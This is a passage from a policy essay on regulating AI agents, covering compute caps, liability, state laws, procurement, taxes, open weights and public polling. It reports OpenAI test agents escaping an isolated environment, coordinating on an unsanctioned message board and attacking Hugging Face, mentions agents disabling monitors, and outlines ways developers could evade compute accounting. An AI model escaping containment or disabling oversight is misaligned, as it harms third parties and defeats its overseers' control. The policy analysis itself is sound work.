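A company can avoid a rule about agents by no longer selling them. A small business could still put together an agent, even if none of its suppliers sold one. It could buy access to a model from one company, download a free scaffold, rent storage for the agent's notes from another company and add a third company's connection to its bank.

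The planning definition handles this fairly well if the developer trained the model on long jobs, because that training happened regardless of what the developer later sold. The other definitions mostly describe a complete system, so they would cover the business that assembled the agent and perhaps no one else. Small businesses are the least able to judge whether an agent is safe, and a regulator would have to supervise thousands of them instead of a few suppliers.

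China's opinions recognise the problem and call for better security in access to models, in the interfaces other software uses to call them, and in add-on tools. The companion rules are less clear about suppliers. Their draft defined a provider as anyone using AI to provide humanlike services. 董 and 汪 point out that the final version dropped this definition without settling whether companies that supply only the underlying model count as providers.

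They would make a supplier's duties depend on what it knows and controls. A supplier of a general model would normally have only basic duties, such as using lawful training data and maintaining technical security. If it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model for a risky service, it would have to take reasonable steps to limit that use. It could be liable if it knowingly supported an illegal service. They also want suppliers to set terms of use, watch for risky patterns of calls to the model and cut customers off when necessary.

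The same scheme could work for agents. A supplier can see that a customer's software has called its model every few seconds for three days, each time with a longer file of notes. It can't easily see whether a person approves each step, and if the customer splits the calls between two suppliers, each sees only some of them. If the customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there are no calls for a supplier to monitor.

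A company can also replace one long-running agent with several that each run briefly. A one-hour limit on each agent would hardly affect a team of coding agents that each work for a few minutes, so the limit would have to apply to the whole project.

Splitting a product is sometimes the law's intended effect. ByteDance directed users of the discontinued characters in its Doubao app to Maoxiang, a separate companion app that reportedly has its own review and anti-addiction system. This puts the regulated activity in one place, although Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" verify a user's age. Just Security also notes that a general assistant can become a confidant even if it wasn't designed as one, so removing the characters doesn't guarantee that emotional dependence will move to the regulated app.

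### Rules for models and rules for products

When the scaffold supplies most of the agency, a rule that covers only the model will miss it. An inspector can't tell from the weights whether a customer is running the model in a loop.

The model still matters, because reinforcement learning on long tasks makes every later scaffold more effective. A rule could prohibit or limit this kind of training, and it would apply to developers whether they sold an agent, a chatbot or only the weights. For open-weight models, it would have to apply before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

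The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. When regulators decide whether such a model poses a "systemic risk", they can consider its level of autonomy and the tools it can use, among other factors. This lets them look at what the model can do as part of an agent. But tools are usually part of the system, not the model, so a developer could offer a model without tools and its customers could add them immediately.

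A rule about permissions has to apply to whoever connects the model to email, money or code. For finished products, that is often a large company that a regulator can easily find. 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要"持证上岗"了* (2026) reports that agents preinstalled on phones will need certification in China. A phone maker chooses the model, the scaffold and the default permissions, so it can't easily blame a supplier for how they work together.

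These two kinds of rule would cover different cases. A limit on training for long-term results would restrain developers even if they sold their products in pieces, while a limit on what an assembled product may do without approval would cover a model that got its goal from a prompt. The second rule could define "agent" as any combination of software, regardless of who made the parts or whether they were sold together, that can cause specified effects without a person's approval, such as spending more than a set amount or changing its own permissions.

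That definition would cover a simple program that automatically pays a large bill every month, so it would need an exception for fixed instructions that a person wrote and can read. It would also clearly cover someone who downloads open weights, writes a scaffold at home and gives the resulting agent a bank login, but an inspector would first have to find out that the agent existed.

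## Policy levers and whether they can be enforced

An agent running on a home computer is very hard for an inspector to detect. Data centres, company accounts and injured people are much easier to find, so most proposals for restraining AI rely on one of these. How well they would restrain agents depends on how closely the visible evidence is connected to agency.

### Compute accounting and compute caps

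Aguirre's package combines accounting for computation, caps on it, strict liability and tiered rules. Developers would report the computation behind every model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or 10¹⁸ operations per second to run. They would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic record to each output. The caps would start at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. When Aguirre published these figures in March 2025, no model had used 10²⁷ operations. If a government adopted that cap now, some products on sale might already exceed it.

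These rules act on chips, which come from very few suppliers. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of chips used for AI. Aguirre wants controls built into the hardware. These controls could limit the size of a cluster by blocking connections to chips outside an approved list, or shut a chip down when its licence for a set amount of computation runs out. An inspector could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its signed reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km away.

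Computation is therefore fairly easy to measure, but the total reveals little about what kind of system it produced. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that turning it into an agent, through reinforcement learning on long tasks, takes another 5%. The total rises to 1.26 × 10²⁶.

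| System | Training operations | Developer must report it? | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, trained only to predict text | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| The same model, trained further as an agent | 1.26 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| The text predictor, running in a customer's scaffold | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| A text predictor with ten times as much training | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |
| A small agent (10¹¹ parameters, 10¹³ tokens, plus 5%) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

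The cap sorts systems by size, so it doesn't distinguish tools from agents, and the only system it prohibits here is a tool. A cap that allowed the first system and prohibited the second would have to fall between 1.2 and 1.26 × 10²⁶, and it would still allow any agent with slightly fewer parameters. The 5% for extra training is an assumption, and developers may use far more. But even if the extra training doubled the total to 2.4 × 10²⁶, a larger predictor could have the same total.

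The limit on operations per second is no better at picking out agents. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an agent running on this model at 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A team of 1,000, the size of Anthropic's second Fermat team, would use 2 × 10¹⁷, a fifth of the reporting threshold. The cap would allow half a million such agents to work together.

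Aguirre calls compute limits a somewhat blunt tool, since computation is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He would use them against superintelligence and rely on liability and regulation for weaker agents. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Developers could stay under the cap by getting more out of each operation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold about every two and a half years, making a fixed cap less restrictive. His accounting includes fine-tuning and, when a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, the larger one's training. But it leaves out discarded trial models, so a company could train ten models at 9 × 10²⁶ operations each, keep the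 best, and report a tenth of the computation it had used.

Aguirre's list of hardware features includes "attested training", in which chips produce cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a model. This could reveal more than a total. An inspector who could read the code could see whether the developer had rewarded the model for finishing long tasks. This would be more intrusive than the lightest version of Aguirre's scheme, in which inspectors never see data or models. A developer could also get around it by having one system do the tasks and training another to predict the records, because the second system's training would look like ordinary text prediction.

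### Strict liability and tiered rules

Aguirre would apply strict liability to AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so a company would pay for harm its system caused even if it had been careful. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Liability would also be "joint and several", meaning a victim could recover the full amount from any company involved, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could halt dangerous training.

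A developer could return to fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* define a passive system as one that can take few actions even after modest modification. A company therefore couldn't make its system qualify as passive just by adding an approval button, because a customer could remove the button. Few capable language models would qualify either, since anyone can add a scaffold that lets them take actions.

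The exemption for small models is easier to exploit. Its threshold would be at most a tenth of the caps, so no more than 10²⁶ training operations. The agent that took 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations to train would exceed that threshold, but one trained with a quarter fewer operations could qualify no matter how autonomous it was.

The tiers add duties before anyone has been harmed. In the table, "safety case" means a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

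| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a permanent off-switch |
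| RT-4 | Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

RT-3 might amount to a ban for now, because nobody knows how to guarantee such a limit for a capable general agent. An inspector would also have to predict how autonomous a system would be to decide whether the developer needed approval to train it.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

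It is unclear who would be liable for an AI agent's conduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. When a customer is involved, it is also unclear whether the customer or the model's developer is to blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable for conduct by an agent that would be criminal if a person did it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the gaps in liability are largest for model developers.

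A victim might sue for negligence instead. But in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. An agent might save its owner $5 but have a 1% chance of costing a stranger $1,000. Under strict liability, the owner expects to pay $10 to save $5, so has reason to leave the agent off. Under negligence, an owner who took reasonable care pays nothing and can keep using it.

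The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, which makes these gaps more important. Several bills in Congress would fill some of them:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. It would cover both operators and developers.
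- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Victims could sue over a defective design or a missing warning.

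Product liability may be a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and hadn't sold them to anyone. Europe has the same problem. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, and renewed calls for liability rules after the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn.

British regulators have started with existing law. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announces a joint statement by the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The statement, issued on 30 October, covers how existing rules apply to personal agents. In November, the financial regulator set out its own expectations. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company could come under financial regulation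 once its agents can arrange loans, make payments or invest for consumers.

This approach depends on what an agent does, so nobody has to decide whether it has goals. It also depends on companies telling regulators what they are about to launch. The same regulators wrote to ministers to set out what they expect of firms launching agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

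Companies can be held liable for tools as well as agents. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries, despite the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Liability therefore steers companies away from agents only if agents cause more harm than tools or the law treats agents more harshly.

Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay only $500 million a year. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. The Hugging Face attack might be such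 a case. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, and Aguirre himself thinks liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks.

Another bill, the AI AGENT Act, would increase the use of agents. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), it would give agents access to online platforms and require them to be loyal to their users. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that it would also let the Federal Trade Commission create a registry of sellers. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which he cited. Congress is mostly considering how to make agents safer, rather than how to reduce their number.

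### State laws based on size

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

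Revenue, training computation and published documents are fairly easy to check. Incidents are harder, because an inspector mostly relies on the company to report them. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Reputation and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more than the fine.

None of these laws limits how autonomous a product may be, but they could provide evidence needed for a limit, such as how often agents disable their monitors. Their main duties usually wouldn't apply to a small company that runs an open-weight agent for a month, even if the company gave the agent access to its customers' bank accounts.

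Congress may override the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would almost certainly block a state limit on training for long tasks, but a state rule about what an agent may do without approval might survive because it concerns use rather than development.

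Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the government blocked a model early enough, it could prevent the publication of the model's weights, which can't be undone by fining the developer afterward.

### Public funding and procurement

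Governments can also fund tool AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable AI. It would fund security features in chips, methods for proving that a program has a working off-switch, a national effort to rewrite software to be verifiably secure, and scientific research that uses AI.

These are mostly good candidates because they would help defence more than agent research. But the quickest way to rewrite a country's software is probably to use thousands of coding agents, so the programme could reduce the danger from agents while greatly increasing the government's use of them.

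Public grants are easy to audit, and nobody has much reason to evade them, but they are small compared with company revenue. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany announced for LawZero is a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. Public money can support research that companies neglect, but at this level it can't fund competitors to their products.

Procurement gives a government more influence for the same money, because it is buying the software anyway. A ministry could require a complete log of an agent's actions and a monitor that the agent has no permission to edit, then check both under the contract. A supplier could build these features only for its government customers, although a single version for everyone might be cheaper.

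Governments can also control how AI agents use public services. A tax office can decide whether an agent may file someone's return and which steps the person has to confirm. Loosemore complains that nobody senior in the British government has published a position on this, which leaves technology companies to set the rules by default.

### Taxes and subsidies

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that a government deciding which innovations to favour for workers' sake should consider whether a technology complements labour, how much the affected workers earn, and how large a share of the product's cost is wages. Steering is more valuable where the safety net is weak. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering first rises and then falls, until it is better to redistribute income directly. If AI agents are about to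 do most work, this is a reason to prepare for redistribution instead of subsidising tools.

Their criteria also don't include goals or memory, so a tax based on lost wages would apply to a translation tool as readily as to an agent.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider the risk of misuse instead. In their model, society gradually learns how dangerous a technology is, and some industries can't easily return to the old technology after a disaster. The best policy is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A uniform tax helps but generally isn't enough, because the right speed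 differs between industries.

This fits the evidence on agents fairly well, since a bad edit to a program is easier to reverse than a bad payment. But the tax might have to be very large. In the earlier example of 10,000 customer emails a month, having staff check the drafts cost $8,000 and letting the software reply by itself cost $500. To remove the difference, the tax would have to be $7,500, or 15 times the price of the agent's work.

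A tax inspector could check a company's sales of AI agents by reading its invoices. But customers could avoid a tax on agents alone by buying the model and the scaffold separately, or by running open weights on their own machines. A tax on all computation would be harder to avoid, but it would also apply to tool AI.

### Restraint by developers

Developers know what they are training, so they can be more precise than any outside inspector. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model scored 33%.

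The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. Most of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Filtering also removes knowledge without reducing agency, so the model can still plan and carry out long tasks. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can train some of the missing knowledge back in.

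Restraint is harder for a company to sustain alone if it drives away customers, but American companies take a legal risk if they coordinate. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

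Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies kept releasing products. But antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so an actual pact to delay agents could break the law even if its purpose was safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. When the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

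A law that requires every company to slow down would avoid most of this problem, so companies that want a slowdown have a good reason to lobby for such a law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic has done the reverse by circulating a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act proposed by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte. He argues that Anthropic's draft might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

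### Open weights and rival states

Open-weight models weaken every policy lever that depends on a supplier. Users don't need anyone's approval for their scaffolds, there may be no invoice, and victims may be unable to find whoever ran the agent. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

Compute controls offer only a little help, partly because adding a scaffold requires no training. The extra 5% of training in the earlier example is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which about 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, a common model in 2025, could do in ten weeks at full speed. Aguirre's rules would add the original model's training to the total, so whoever did the extra training would have to report it. But a cluster of 900 chips would fall just below the size that needs continuing permission from a remote supervisor, and an inspector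 might never notice it.

It is most practical for governments to act before a model's weights are published, when one developer holds the only copy. This works for developers within a government's reach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's outline, the AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from deploying AI in the United States unless they named a representative to receive lawsuits. That would affect a company that wants American customers, but a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online would have little to lose by ignoring the requirement.

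Limits are even harder to enforce on rival states, since nobody can sue or fine them into compliance. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would first pause training above the cap, but could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. It would then make an agreement with China and other chip-making countries, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Countries that did not join would lose access to advanced chips.

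The concentration of chip manufacturing makes this more plausible than most arms control for software. That advantage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips, and the scheme doesn't cover older chips without the new controls. It also has the same problem as caps, because two governments could verify that neither had trained a model above 10²⁷ operations while both ran millions of agents on smaller models, in separate groups that each stayed below the per-second limit. They might accept that if they mainly fear superintelligence.

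### Cloning, edited embryos and mirror life

Scientists and governments have held back some kinds of research before. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning after researchers announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since.

The norm against editing inheritable human genes has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. One determined researcher was able to break the norm, although it has mostly held since.

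Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) asked researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to support attempts. Some members of the group had previously worked toward creating mirror cells. The group wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

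The table compares these cases with two activities in AI. The ratings are judgements.

| Activity | Demand | Visibility to an inspector | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Very small | Moderate, because it needs a clinic and a pregnancy | Few specialised teams |
| Editing inheritable genes | Small, but growing | Moderate, often only after a birth | Many laboratories |
| Creating mirror bacteria | Very small | Moderate, after years of specialised work | Very few |
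| Training a leading AI model | Enormous | High, because of the chips and electricity | Few companies |
| Building an agent from open weights | Large | Very low | Millions of people |

Mirror life is the closest match to the steering proposal because scientists are trying to stop one dangerous product while allowing useful related research to continue. They acted before anyone had built it or had customers for it, whereas agents already exist and have customers. The three biological cases therefore offer little hope of stopping people from assembling agents. They offer somewhat more hope of restricting how the largest models are trained, because only a few companies train them and the work is highly visible, which partly makes up for the demand. Commercial incentives will keep favoring agents, but they don't make the outcome inevitable.

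### Political support

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the broadest political statement in favour of an approach like this. By 5 December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman, Daron Acemoglu, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, labour unions and evangelical groups. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the American labour federation, added a statement calling for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

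The declaration favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" over a "race to replace" people. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe, along with strong public support. It also opposes systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless it is obvious that people can control them. The declaration asks developers not to design AI that would deserve legal personhood. It doesn't call for a ban on ordinary agents, which helps explain why so many different people signed it.

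Aguirre's Future of Life Institute supports the declaration and paid for polling on its principles. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. For some questions, respondents chose between two statements.

| Statement in line with the declaration | Opposing statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
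| AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, and society limits concentrated power, protects children and privacy, and makes companies accountable | AI moves fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works | 80% to 10% |
| AI stays under human control, and people decide what to delegate and can stop it | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
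| AI builders are responsible for harms, with clear safety standards and honest reporting | Accountability focuses on "real negligence and fraud", with light oversight | 72% to 15% |

On the first question, 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73% of Trump's preferred the first statement. Other questions asked only whether people agreed. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, while 9% disagreed. For highly autonomous systems, 77% wanted review before development and independent oversight with real authority.

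Margins this large can't be sampling error, but the questions' wording probably contributed to them. The first question combines human control with privacy and child protection, so someone who cares about only one of these has a reason to choose that answer. The agree-or-disagree questions don't mention any downsides. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, calls human control the most popular principle, at 83%, but the institute's poll report gives 85% for people's authority to understand, limit and override AI.

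The poll shows much clearer support for oversight, liability and an off-switch than for slowing agents. Someone who agrees that people should decide what to delegate may still want an agent to arrange the trip to Lisbon. None of the published questions asked whether voters would accept a slower or more expensive assistant, or a longer wait for new medicines, to keep people in charge.
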